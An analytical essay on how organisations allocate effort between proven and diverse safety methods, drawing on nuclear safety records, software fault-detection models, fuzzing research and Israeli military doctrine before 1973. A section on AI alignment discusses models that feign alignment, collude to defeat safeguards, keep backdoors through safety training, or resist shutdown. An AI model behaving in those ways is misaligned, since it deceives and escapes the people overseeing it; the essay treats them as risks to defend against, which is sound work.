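A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not. Whether an organisation counts it as a success or a warning can determine which way its budget moves. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, cite an old estimate by the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich that for every manufacturing incident with serious consequences, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. A factory that treats the harmless incidents as warnings would count 330 warnings, rather than 300 good results and 30 bad ones.

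Experiments published by the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley in 2008 suggest that people often choose the first interpretation. Participants judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded. Participants who were told about earlier near misses also made riskier choices than those who were not. The experiments used invented situations and did not show how an organisation divides its budget.

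Near misses can precede disasters by years. Before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the same sequence of events had occurred at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, but the operators had not learned from it. Marcus and Nichols caution that such warnings look much clearer in hindsight, because staff must pick them out from much other information every day.

Organisations can learn more from rare events by writing hypothetical histories of what might have happened. According to Levitt and March, these histories draw on a richer set of interpretations and cause less political conflict than inquiries into real accidents. But the histories can be wrong, because someone has to imagine how the event would have ended.

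### Evidence from safety records

Nuclear power provides some of the few figures on spending in a hazardous industry. Marcus and Nichols reviewed several studies that used reports of significant events at American plants, such as the degradation of important safety equipment or an unplanned release of radioactivity. The ten worst plants averaged 2.7 of these events a year, compared with 0.23 at the 14 best.

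Between 1985 and 1989, average spending on operations and maintenance rose by 77% at plants on the regulator's watch list, which covered those with the worst suspected safety problems, and by 36% in the comparison group. This supports the idea that organisations spend more after bad news, but plants in poor condition may have needed more repairs, and regulators had considerable influence over what the plants spent. The totals also do not show whether the money went to familiar methods or new ones.

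Across 74 plants between 1980 and 1985, those owned by less profitable utilities tended to have more significant events in a later period. Marcus and Nichols urged caution because their study used many variables for a small sample. They also examined two plants closely, including one with a strong safety reputation that lost a lot of its resources. They concluded that organisations in this position react to problems instead of preparing for them, and often change only after painful public incidents.

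Organisations drift into danger partly because savings are easier to measure than safety. A manager who cuts an inspection sees the lower cost in the next set of accounts, while evidence of the added risk may be weak or ambiguous.

Evidence from other industries suggests that organisations retain lessons from failures longer than lessons from successes. In a 2010 study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly than knowledge gained from successes (cited in Liu and Triantis, *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*). Studies of airlines and mining have found that more severe failures prompt more learning.

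Organisations still forget what they learn from failure. A 2015 study by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler described a cycle of learning and forgetting among drug makers after serious errors. Liu and Triantis used this study and accounts of NASA's two shuttle disasters to build a simulation. In their model, a serious error raises an organisation's attention to safety, which then declines at a rate proportional to its current level. Knowledge about safety rises and falls with attention, after a delay, and another error becomes more likely as the organisation loses that knowledge.

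In the simulation, firms that put more emphasis on safety had fewer errors, so they gained less knowledge from failure. Successful organisations therefore have to learn about failure in other ways, such as testing or studying other organisations' accidents. Carelessness would not be a better policy, because the knowledge gained from errors is useful mainly for preventing errors of the same kind. Liu and Triantis added no new data, and the result depends partly on their assumptions about how attention and knowledge behave.

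### Evidence from business strategy

Research on business strategy provides more direct evidence that successful firms resist change. In 2000, Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith published a study of American airlines and trucking companies that had to adapt to deregulation. Firms that had been more successful before deregulation persisted more with their existing strategies afterwards, which hurt their performance. The same pattern appeared in a laboratory study, where successful participants were more confident in their strategies and less likely to seek information from critics.

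It can still be hard to tell whether a firm repeats an activity because it is trapped or because it is good at it. Charlotte Ren and two colleagues studied aircraft projects launched around the world between 1944 and 2000. Firms could develop an aircraft themselves, develop it with a partner or build it under licence. In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, Ren explains that firms tended to choose the approach that matched their existing abilities. An experienced firm's good results therefore don't prove that experience improved its performance, because the firm may have chosen the approach that already suited it best. But Ren thinks this habit can cause firms to overlook better opportunities.

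Self-interest can keep a method in place even when people know it has fallen behind. *The Success Trap in Organizational Learning*, by Askvik and Espedal, describes an engineering firm that had about 80% of the world market for presses used in making beet sugar. A foreign competitor then developed better and cheaper technology. The firm took eight years to respond effectively, by which time its share had fallen to 25%.

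Askvik and Espedal argue that cognitive limits do not fully explain such delays. When an organisation defines one technology as its main strength, experts in that technology gain status and resources, and they may then resist information that threatens their position. If this happens in a safety organisation, better statistics on marginal risk reduction may change little, because the people who would lose money and influence have a reason to dispute them. The evidence is thin, however, because Askvik and Espedal selected the case from 20 changes at five organisations for seeming to illustrate a success trap. It shows how politics might sustain such a trap, but not how often this happens.

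The studies differ in how closely they measure safety effort:

| Research | Main measures | Safety effort measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Nichols, nuclear plants | Operating and maintenance spending, significant events | Partly, but not by method |
| Madsen and Desai, orbital launches | Launch successes and failures | No, only outcomes |
| Liu and Triantis, simulation | Attention, knowledge and errors in a model | Only in the model |
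| Dillon and Tinsley, experiments | Judgements and risky choices | No |
| Audia, Locke and Smith, airlines and trucking | Changes in strategy, business performance | No |
| Ren and colleagues, aircraft projects | Ways of launching new products, performance | No |
| Askvik and Espedal, engineering firm | Market share, response to competition | No |

The strategy studies make it plausible that a safety organisation would overinvest in familiar methods, but none of the studies in the table compares how an organisation divided its safety budget before and after a run of successes.

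### When staying with a proven method is right

Researchers often study the choice between exploitation and exploration as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide how often to play the one that looks best. Each play of another machine may provide useful information, but it uses a turn the gambler could have spent on the current favourite.

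The value of exploration depends on how much time is left to use what it reveals. Suppose a proven safety method removes 6 points of risk each quarter. An untried method has a 20% chance of removing 12 points a quarter and an 80% chance of removing none, and a one-quarter trial would show which. Over T quarters, the proven method removes 6T points. Starting with a trial removes an average of 2.4 points in the first quarter and 7.2 in each later one, since the organisation returns to the proven method if the trial fails.

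The two plans are equal after four quarters. Over twelve quarters, the plan that starts with a trial removes 81.6 points on average, compared with 72 for the proven method. If the trial takes four quarters instead of one, the plans do not become equal until the 16th quarter. An organisation with a short project, or one that needs a long time to judge a new method, can be right to keep funding the proven method.

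Posen and Levinthal (2011) point out in *Chasing a Moving Target* that organisations often justify change by arguing that new circumstances have made their existing knowledge less useful. But if conditions keep changing quickly, new discoveries will also become outdated, leaving the organisation less time to benefit from them.

Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025), in *Cautious Exploitation*, make a broader case for staying with the option that looks best. They simulated bandit problems with many more options than earlier researchers had used. In a wide range of settings, the simulated organisations did well if they almost always chose the option they currently thought best but revised their beliefs slowly.

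An organisation can make two opposite errors. It can persist with an inferior method, as in a competency trap, or abandon a good one after a few bad results. Revising beliefs slowly makes the second error less likely. Suppose an organisation believes its current method succeeds 80% of the time and an alternative 70%, and that after each trial it moves its belief part of the way towards the latest result. If it moves halfway, one failure lowers its estimate of the current method to 40% and it switches. If it moves a tenth of the way, one failure lowers the estimate to 72% and it stays. It switches only after a second failure, which lowers the estimate to about 65%.

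Levinthal and Schliesmann found an important exception. Deliberate exploration is more useful when the main difficulty is finding a good option and its quality is obvious once found. In their example, Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament, each material either gave enough light or did not. Slow revision is most valuable when good options sometimes produce bad results, as with ways of organising product development.

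It can take years to judge whether a safety programme works, which is a reason to be patient with it. But an organisation may also need to discover a failure mode that nobody has imagined, which its existing methods are unlikely to reveal. An organisation that stays with what has worked also relies on bad results to lower its confidence in the current method and prompt a search for alternatives. Where serious failures are very rare, those results may not appear until the first disaster.

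Exploration can have value even if it teaches the organisation nothing. Fang and Levinthal (2009) studied problems that require several stages of decisions to solve. Always choosing the option with the highest estimated value could produce a worse average result than sometimes choosing others, even when the organisation's beliefs were unbiased. An organisation may therefore have reason to keep using several safety methods even if it has estimated each one's value correctly.

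Success can also support exploration. Profitable organisations have slack, meaning people and money beyond what they need for current work, and Levitt and March note that slack makes unplanned innovation easier. Levinthal and March concluded from research on risk-taking that people explore more when they fall short of their targets or far exceed them. Modest success, close to the target, tends to make people cautious.

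This could be a problem especially for safety programmes. A plant whose target is no serious accidents can at best meet it, whereas a business can far exceed a sales target. Even a perfect record may therefore leave the plant's managers cautious, although a profitable parent company could still give them slack.

*Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature*, a simulation study, supports the idea that early success can harm an organisation's later performance and survival more than success that comes later. Skill at exploration develops slowly, and an organisation that succeeds early has had less time to build it. The effect also depended on how the organisation adjusted its targets in response to its own past results and those of others.

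## What a second, different method adds

A second safety method is useful to the extent that it finds problems the first one misses. A method with a poor overall record can therefore add more than repeating one with a good record. Researchers in software testing have studied this choice closely, because software teams have many ways to look for faults and limited time to use them.

### A model of fault detection

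In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) considered a single program and two methods of finding faults in it, A and B. For example, method A might be running the program on randomly chosen inputs, and method B might be having an analyst read the code.

Each method finds some faults more easily than others. Let m_A(i) be the chance that one use of method A misses fault i, and let E be the average over the faults a program may contain, giving more weight to common faults. On average, one use of A misses a share E(m_A) of these faults.

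Now suppose the team uses A twice, with fresh inputs the second time. For any particular fault, the two uses are independent, so the chance that both miss it is m_A(i)². Averaged over all faults, the share that both uses miss is

E(m_A²) = (E m_A)² + Var(m_A).

The variance, Var(m_A), measures how much A's miss rate differs between faults. If A were equally likely to find every fault, the variance would be zero, and the second use would find the same share of the remaining faults as the first use found of the original faults. In practice, the first use mostly removes the faults that A finds easily, so the second use finds a smaller share.

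If the team uses A and then B, the share that both miss is

E(m_A m_B) = E(m_A) × E(m_B) + Cov(m_A, m_B).

The covariance, Cov(m_A, m_B), is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if B easily finds what A tends to miss, and the two methods then do better together than they would if their misses were unrelated. A second use of A cannot have this advantage, because the covariance is then the variance of m_A, which is never negative.

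The same formulas apply to reliability if they weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. This can change which method looks better, because a method may find many faults that rarely cause a failure.

### An example with two kinds of fault

Suppose a program has two equally common kinds of fault. Method A misses 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, and method B does the reverse.

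| Methods used | First kind missed | Second kind missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B once | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A twice | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| A, then B | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Methods A and B each miss 50% of faults when used once on their own. Using A a second time lowers the share of missed faults to 41%, while using B after A lowers it to 9%.

Now suppose the company compares the methods on test programs that contain only the first kind of fault. A misses 10% of these faults and B misses 90%. The company would expect to miss 1% of faults if it used A twice and 9% if it used A and then B, so it puts its whole budget into A. In real use, it misses 41% of faults, when it would have missed 9% by using A and then B.

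More testing of the same kind makes the company more confident in its choice. Using A a third time lowers the share of missed faults from 1% to 0.1% in the tests, but only from 41% to 36.5% in real use.

### The railway experiment

Littlewood and colleagues applied their model to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters had trained half of a group of 88 computer science students to check code by reading it and the other half to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. They examined two simulated signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, so they knew what each method missed.

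Some faults were much easier for one group. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that would remain after two rounds of work:

| Program | Checking twice | Testing twice | Checking, then testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% |
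| Second | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| Both combined | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% |

Checking was the better method in both programs, but a round of checking followed by a round of testing left fewer faults than two rounds of checking. This was true even in the first program, where the covariance was slightly positive. So two methods can be worth combining even if they tend to miss the same faults, as long as they overlap less than two rounds of the same method would.

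The experiment is modest evidence about real organisations. The participants were students, and the experimenters chose only faults that either method could in principle detect. The combined figures are calculations, since nobody applied both methods to the same program.

### Diminishing returns within one method

The software engineer Boris Beizer made a similar point about testing before this model existed. He argued that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot deal with, which he called the pesticide paradox. In *Software Testing Techniques* (Beizer, 1990), he added that test suites wear out because programmers learn which mistakes the tests catch and make fewer of them. The same tests then find less in each new release, and this happens faster when programmers get better feedback.

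Beizer did not think this meant that software kept getting safer, because people use their improved skill to build more complex software, which brings new kinds of bug. A team can therefore release what it believes is its best-tested product and see it fail worse than any earlier version. Beizer based this on what he had seen in the industry and gave no measurements of how quickly tests become less effective.

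In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured diminishing returns in a widely used form of automated testing. A program called a fuzzer generates very large numbers of inputs and runs the software on them to see whether it crashes. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

Researchers found that each new vulnerability required an exponential increase in computing. An organisation might have to double its machines for every additional bug it wanted to find in the same time. At that rate, finding ten more bugs would take 1,024 times as many machines.

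Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. It then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five new critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. Google could take some comfort from how hard it is to attack well-tested software by fuzzing, but an attacker who used a different method might find the remaining bugs with much less effort.

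The exponential law holds because a few bugs are easy for a fuzzer to reach and a great many are very hard. It would not hold if only one bug remained or if all bugs were equally easy to find. But the fuzzer's progress on one program, libxml2, unexpectedly sped up after a slower period, so an organisation can't be sure from poor recent results that a method has little left to find.

Böhme and Falk also concluded that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. This second result largely follows from how they did the calculation. They simulated most of the larger fleets by taking the times at which a fuzzer had made its discoveries and dividing them by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they find without any overhead. Real fleets would do worse, so new discoveries probably require more machines than they estimated.

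Together, the two results show how a programme's figures can improve while it adds little safety. Fuzzing with a larger budget would find known kinds of bug sooner, so a manager who measured speed would see a large improvement, even though the number of new bugs found would hardly change.

Organisations can also respond by improving the method they already use. Security researchers who discussed the findings with Böhme and Falk suggested building better fuzzers as well as combining fuzzing with other techniques. One pointed out that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs can explore more of a program with much less computing. Such an improvement changes which bugs the method misses, so it can have some of the same benefits as adding a second method.

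### When more of the same method is better

A second method may be too weak to justify its cost. Critics have long raised this objection to design diversity, in which separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version can keep working when another fails. According to Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents argue that better engineering of a single version could bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity. Supporters reply that nobody has proved this. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that design diversity increases reliability but no agreement on how much.

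The fault-detection model gives an exact answer to the objection. After one use of A, another use of A is better than a use of B at the same cost if

E(m_A²) < E(m_A m_B).

The team should compare the methods only on the faults that A has already missed. In the two-kind example, 90% of those faults are of the second kind, and using A again would find only 18% of all the missed faults. B is the better choice if it would find more than 18%.

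B can be much weaker than A and still add as much as a second use of A. If B found none of the first kind of fault and 20% of the second, it would find only 10% of all faults on its own, compared with 50% for A. Used after A, it would still find as many new faults as a second use of A, and it would find more if it caught even slightly more than 20% of the second kind.

A weak method can also become worth using later. Suppose B finds 15% of each kind of fault. A second use of A would find 18% of the remaining faults, so the team should use A again. A third would find only 11% of what then remained, so the team should use B next.

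If B is as good as in the original example, the team would need to use A 17 times to do better than using A and B once each. B would be a better purchase than more uses of A even if it cost 15 times as much.

Concentrating on A is right if the second kind of fault is rare enough. Let w be the share of faults of the second kind. Using A twice misses 1% of the first kind and 81% of the second, or 0.01 + 0.8w overall. Using A and then B misses 9% whatever the value of w. The two are equal when w is 10%, so using A twice is better when w is lower. If the aim is to prevent failures rather than find faults, w should be the share of failures that the second kind causes.

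Choosing between the two options therefore requires knowing the mix of faults in real use, because a different mix can reverse the choice. Using the railway data, Littlewood and colleagues divided the planted faults into two classes and calculated the share that each option would miss in a new program with equal numbers of each class. Testing twice would miss 19.2% of the faults, slightly fewer than the 19.4% missed by checking and then testing, although the covariance was still negative.

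That small reversal may not be real. The calculation assumed that all the faults in a class were equally hard to find, which makes repeating a method look better than it is. On the original mix of faults, this assumption put the share missed by two rounds of checking at 20.7%, while the full data gave 24.4%. The assumption hardly changed the figure for using both methods.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an organisation should spread its effort as evenly as possible among its methods. If it has three methods and can apply them five times in total, it should use two of them twice and the third once. The proof assumes that the organisation has no preference between the methods, whether it uses each one once or several times. The researchers thought this unlikely unless an organisation arranged it, for example by giving testers extra time until testing was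 as effective as checking. The result doesn't justify equal budgets for methods that differ in quality or cost.

### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call using several layers of protection "defence in depth". In the Swiss cheese model, associated with the psychologist James Reason, each layer is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

How much defence in depth reduces risk depends on whether the methods fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of them add nothing.

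Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time overall. In 1% of cases a shared condition defeats all ten, and otherwise they fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, the same as for a single technique with a 1% failure rate. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk, while one that worked half the time under the shared condition would halve it.

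These are correlated failures, meaning that different methods tend to fail in the same conditions. They can affect AI safety techniques that look quite different. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who studied models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a prompt. Training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour and against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

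### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai examined how far the weaknesses of AI alignment techniques overlap. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may fail to provide safety:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that the technique requires.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
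- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat the technique.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

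For each of the 49 combinations, they used existing research and their own reasoning to judge whether the technique was vulnerable. For example, they judged that collusion between AI systems could not undermine training on human feedback, because people provide all the feedback. They marked the same technique as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because researchers had already produced the effect in models trained that way.

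| Technique | How it works | Failure modes in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards outputs that people prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI system judges outputs against written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
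| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | Cost, generalisation |
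| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have five failure modes in common, so a company that used all three would be less protected than if each failed in different ways. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on techniques like these is highly risky.

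They recommend that research funding should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of others, even over a technique that fails less often. This follows the same logic as choosing B for the faults that A leaves behind. They make three more specific proposals:

- Publicly funded projects should consider Scientist AI and, with more reservations, iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the cost.
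- AI companies should study whether debate works in practice and can be combined with representation engineering.
- Researchers should give high priority to how models generalise from alignment training, since six of the seven techniques are vulnerable there.

Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

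### How far the table can guide funding

Dung and Mai's strongest argument is against relying on the three cheap techniques. These techniques depend on similar training and feedback, and several of Dung and Mai's judgements would have to be wrong for the overlap to disappear. Their proposals for what to fund instead are less well supported because they rest on fewer judgements, some about systems nobody has built.

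The proposal to combine debate with representation engineering depends largely on the judgement that debate protects against deception. In the table, representation engineering already avoids five of the seven failure modes. Debate adds protection only against deception, and both techniques remain vulnerable to poor generalisation. Dung and Mai base their judgement about deception on mathematical results for debate under idealised assumptions, and they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model.

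Some of their written reasoning also conflicts with the table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both. Adding those two would give it four failure modes and weaken their claim that it has among the fewest. They also call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but mark it as unclear in the table. At one point they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception, although the table also lists generalisation.

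A larger problem is that counting failure modes does not measure risk. The table gives all seven equal weight, whereas the fault-detection model weights each kind of fault by how common or harmful it is. If deception were the main danger, debate's one additional protection could matter more than all the others. The table also shows only whether a condition might undermine a technique, and a technique that is not undermined may still miss most of the harm that occurs under that condition.

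Cost differs from the other six problems because an expensive technique may work well if someone pays for it. A funder should therefore count the expense once, in the price of each unit of effort, and not again as a gap in protection.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. Their table is more useful for choosing what to test than for setting a budget. A developer could start by testing the judgements that matter most to a funding decision, such as whether debate exposes models that researchers have trained to deceive.

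They also limited the table to techniques that make a system safe through its training or design, which leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations. They consider these two methods promising additions because the methods work so differently. Monitoring and evaluations may overlap least with alignment training, so the table cannot show whether a company's next engineer should work on debate or on monitoring.

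## Military doctrine after victory

An army can rarely test all its methods at once. Years can pass between wars, so officers may base doctrine largely on one campaign, which the next opponent can also study. Israel's preparations between its 1967 victory and the October 1973 war show in unusual detail how this can happen.

### Israel's victory in 1967

Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967 and defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had about 1,000 tanks and 275 combat aircraft against nearly 2,000 tanks and more than 500 aircraft. Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground, and Egypt lost 85% of its air force in the war. The war killed 983 Israelis.

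In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1996), the US Army historian George Gawrych attributes Israel's 1967 victory to intelligence, the air force and tanks. Intelligence officers knew when Egypt's air defences were exposed and which airfields to hit first. The air force then controlled the sky, and armoured brigades with little or no infantry support drove across the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal.

Israel began the war. Its pilots attacked parked aircraft, and its tanks advanced with no serious threat from the air. The campaign was strong evidence that the methods worked under those conditions, but little evidence of how they would work if the other side struck first.

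### Where the effort went

By 1973 the air force received more than half of Israel's defence budget. It had 432 combat aircraft by the summer of 1972, up from 275 in 1967. The General Staff also gave tanks a larger place in budgets, organisation and tactics. It converted several infantry brigades to armour and neglected infantry and artillery. Mechanised infantry, which had once fought alongside the tanks, was now meant mainly to mop up behind them.

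Commanders expected aircraft to serve as "flying artillery" in place of the guns they lacked. Haim Bar-Lev, chief of staff in the late 1960s, estimated that Egypt had 20 or 30 times as many artillery pieces along the canal as Israel. According to Bronfeld (2015), in *Defense*, nobody proposed to close the gap by buying more artillery.

The director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, promised 48 hours' warning of an attack, and all Israeli war plans relied on that warning. In May 1973, Arab military activity alarmed Israel. Ze'ira's service judged war very unlikely, but the government called up some reservists, at great cost. No attack came. When similar signs appeared in September, senior commanders were less inclined to question the service's judgement.

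They gave that one correct forecast too much weight. A forecaster who predicted peace every time would also have been right in May.

The favoured methods also depended on one another. The army could manage with few guns only if aircraft supported it, and aircraft could do so safely only after destroying the enemy's missile defences. Destroying them would take time, which only an early warning could provide. An intelligence failure would therefore put both the air force and the tanks at risk, making the three methods more likely to fail together.

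### How Egypt planned around each strength

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did not expect to defeat the IDF. He planned a limited war in which Egyptian troops would cross the canal, hold a strip of land and inflict heavy losses, so that Israel and the United States would have to negotiate. This smaller aim allowed his commanders to avoid the kind of fighting Israel did best.

| Israeli strength | Egypt's answer |
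|---|---|
| Intelligence | Hide the preparations inside an annual exercise announced well in advance |
| Air force | Keep the army within 12 to 15 km of the canal, under the cover of ground-based missiles |
| Tanks | Send infantry ahead with portable antitank missiles to wait in ambush |
| Fortified canal bank | Cut through the sand ramparts with high-pressure water pumps |

Very few Egyptians knew the date of the attack. Battalion and company commanders learned it the day before, and platoon commanders six hours before. On 4 October, two days before the attack, the government announced that it was releasing 20,000 troops from service.

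Israeli officers were confident that Egypt would not start a major war until its air force could challenge theirs. Egypt instead bought Soviet surface-to-air missiles to protect its troops. The missiles reached only about 20 km into the Sinai, and the larger ones took at least nine hours to move, so Egypt's plan kept the army close to the canal.

The sand ramparts on the Israeli side were 20 to 25 metres high. With explosives and a bulldozer, 60 men needed five or six hours to open one gap, and they could not work under fire. A young Egyptian officer suggested water pumps, and five pumps could open a gap in about two hours. Israeli planners had estimated that Egypt would need at least 24 hours to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. They apparently missed the significance of the pumps, although Egyptian troops had used them in training exercises.

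### Losses in the first three days

Israel received definite warning of the attack early on 6 October, nine and a half hours before it began, but its intelligence service got the hour wrong. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because she feared losing American support. Israel's force in the Sinai had 18,000 troops and 291 tanks, and within three days Egypt had sent more than 100,000 troops and about 1,000 tanks across the canal.

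Israeli pilots already knew the missiles were dangerous, having lost aircraft to them in fighting along the canal in 1969 and 1970. *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the United States Air Force* (Doyle, 2019) explains that the Israeli air force therefore planned to destroy missile defences before supporting ground troops. The surprise attack forced it to support the troops immediately, and its commander, Binyamin Peled, later said it had to do everything "in reverse order".

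| Israeli force | Loss | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air force, southern front | Up to 14 strike aircraft in three hours | Pilots supported ground troops while Egypt's missile defences were intact |
| Air force, both fronts | 30 aircraft in 27 hours, 44 in 54 hours | The same problem continued in the south and on the Syrian front |
| Armoured division in the Sinai | From 291 tanks to about 100 by midday on 7 October | Infantry ambushed tanks that were rushing to the canal and its surrounded forts |
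| One tank battalion, morning of 8 October | 18 of about 25 tanks within minutes | It attacked a defended position without infantry, artillery or air support |
| Another tank battalion, that afternoon | 18 of 25 tanks within minutes | It charged into a prepared killing zone after fire stopped the battalion beside it |

The 44 aircraft equalled about a tenth of the 1972 fleet. On the ground, the division that attacked on 8 October had only four self-propelled guns in support. Its infantry had not arrived, and most of the air force was trying to prevent a collapse on the Golan Heights, where Syria had attacked. Soldiers and guns that could drive off the Egyptian infantry would have helped this division more than extra tanks.

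The division's commander, Avraham Adan, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of our own doctrine". They believed they had to attack quickly and move the fighting into enemy territory. The defeat also had other causes. The front commander changed the plan shortly after midnight, one brigade took the wrong route, and another division left the area when Adan needed its help.

### Recovery and reform

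The Israeli methods worked much better once Egypt gave up the conditions it had chosen to fight under. On 12 October, Sadat ordered an advance deeper into the Sinai to relieve pressure on Syria. His chief of staff and both field army commanders objected because the tanks would have to leave their missile cover. The attack went ahead on 14 October, and Egypt lost about 250 tanks that day, more than it had lost in the war until then.

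Israeli troops began crossing the canal on the night of 15 October. They destroyed missile sites on the far bank, which opened a gap in the air defences for Israeli aircraft. Aircraft and tanks then supported each other as planned, although the doctrine had assumed that aircraft would open the way for ground troops, not the reverse. By the final ceasefire, Israel had surrounded one of Egypt's two field armies. Alessi-Friedlander (2016), in *Learning to Win when Fighting Outnumbered*, credits the recovery to bold manoeuvre and a willingness to take risks, both of which Israeli officers had also shown in 1967.

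More than 2,800 Israelis died in the war, nearly three times as many as in 1967. The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, blamed military intelligence for misjudging clear signs of war. It also found that Elazar had been overconfident and that the army had no detailed plan for a surprise attack on two fronts.

By 1982 Israel had doubled its standing army, bought many more self-propelled guns and invested in modern armoured carriers for infantry. The air force had acquired drones and airborne warning equipment and gave more attention to missile defences. The IDF kept tanks, its favoured method, at the centre of the army while putting more into the methods that supported them.

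Armed forces can also draw too narrow a lesson from setbacks. American officers studied the war closely and used its lessons to prepare for large conventional battles. Doyle argues that this preparation helped the US Air Force succeed against Iraq in 1991, but also reinforced its neglect of irregular warfare, where its later record was much less clear.

### Had Israel overinvested?

Bronfeld shows that the IDF did more than repeat its 1967 approach. After Egypt began heavy shelling in September 1968, Israeli officers quickly designed the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of fortified posts along the canal, and had 32 posts ready by March 1969. Estimates of the line's cost vary widely. Gawrych gives $235 million, while Bronfeld puts the initial work at about 52 million Israeli lira, roughly the price of three Phantom jets.

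Before 1967, the General Staff bought five batteries of antiaircraft missiles for $30 million. The air force commander opposed the purchase, partly because he wanted the money for aircraft. An organisation that strongly preferred attack could therefore still pay for defence when it saw an immediate need.

It is also unclear what the extra aircraft displaced. After 1967 Israel had effectively no budget limit on buying jets, and its worst shortages were of combat troops and armoured vehicles, so buying fewer aircraft would not necessarily have produced another infantry brigade. Converting an infantry brigade to armour is clearer evidence of a trade-off, because the same soldiers could not do both jobs.

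Bronfeld's strongest criticism is that the army did not properly reconsider how to hold the Sinai against a full-scale attack. It had three years to do so after fighting along the canal ended in August 1970, and the work would have required almost no resources. Two generals, Israel Tal and Ariel Sharon, had argued in 1968 that the forts would not help stop a major crossing. Bronfeld cites Meir Finkel, a retired brigadier general, who proposed that the army should have written and rehearsed an alternative plan to expose the weaknesses of the existing one.

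The argument that Israel overinvested is therefore strongest for planning time and the converted brigades. It is weaker for aircraft, because the air force helped save the Golan Heights and later gained control of the sky over the canal.

Bronfeld names the navy as the exception to Israel's poor preparation. In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Six years later, Israeli missile boats sank several Syrian vessels off Latakia without losing a boat. The contrast with the army fits the idea that failure prompts more change than success, but Israel had ordered its first missile boats before the *Eilat* sank.

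### Japan after Tsushima

In May 1905, a Japanese fleet destroyed most of a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic Sea to the Tsushima Strait. Japan lost three torpedo boats. Its naval planners came to expect that a war with the United States would also be decided by one great battle. Submarines and aircraft would wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and Japanese battleships would then destroy it.

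The Japanese navy invested in battleships, long-range torpedoes and training for night combat. Its *Yamato* and *Musashi* were the largest battleships ever built. It gave much less attention to protecting merchant ships from submarines, although its destroyers had escorted Allied ships in the Mediterranean in 1917 and 1918. It did not set up a single command to organise escorts until November 1943, almost two years into the Pacific war.

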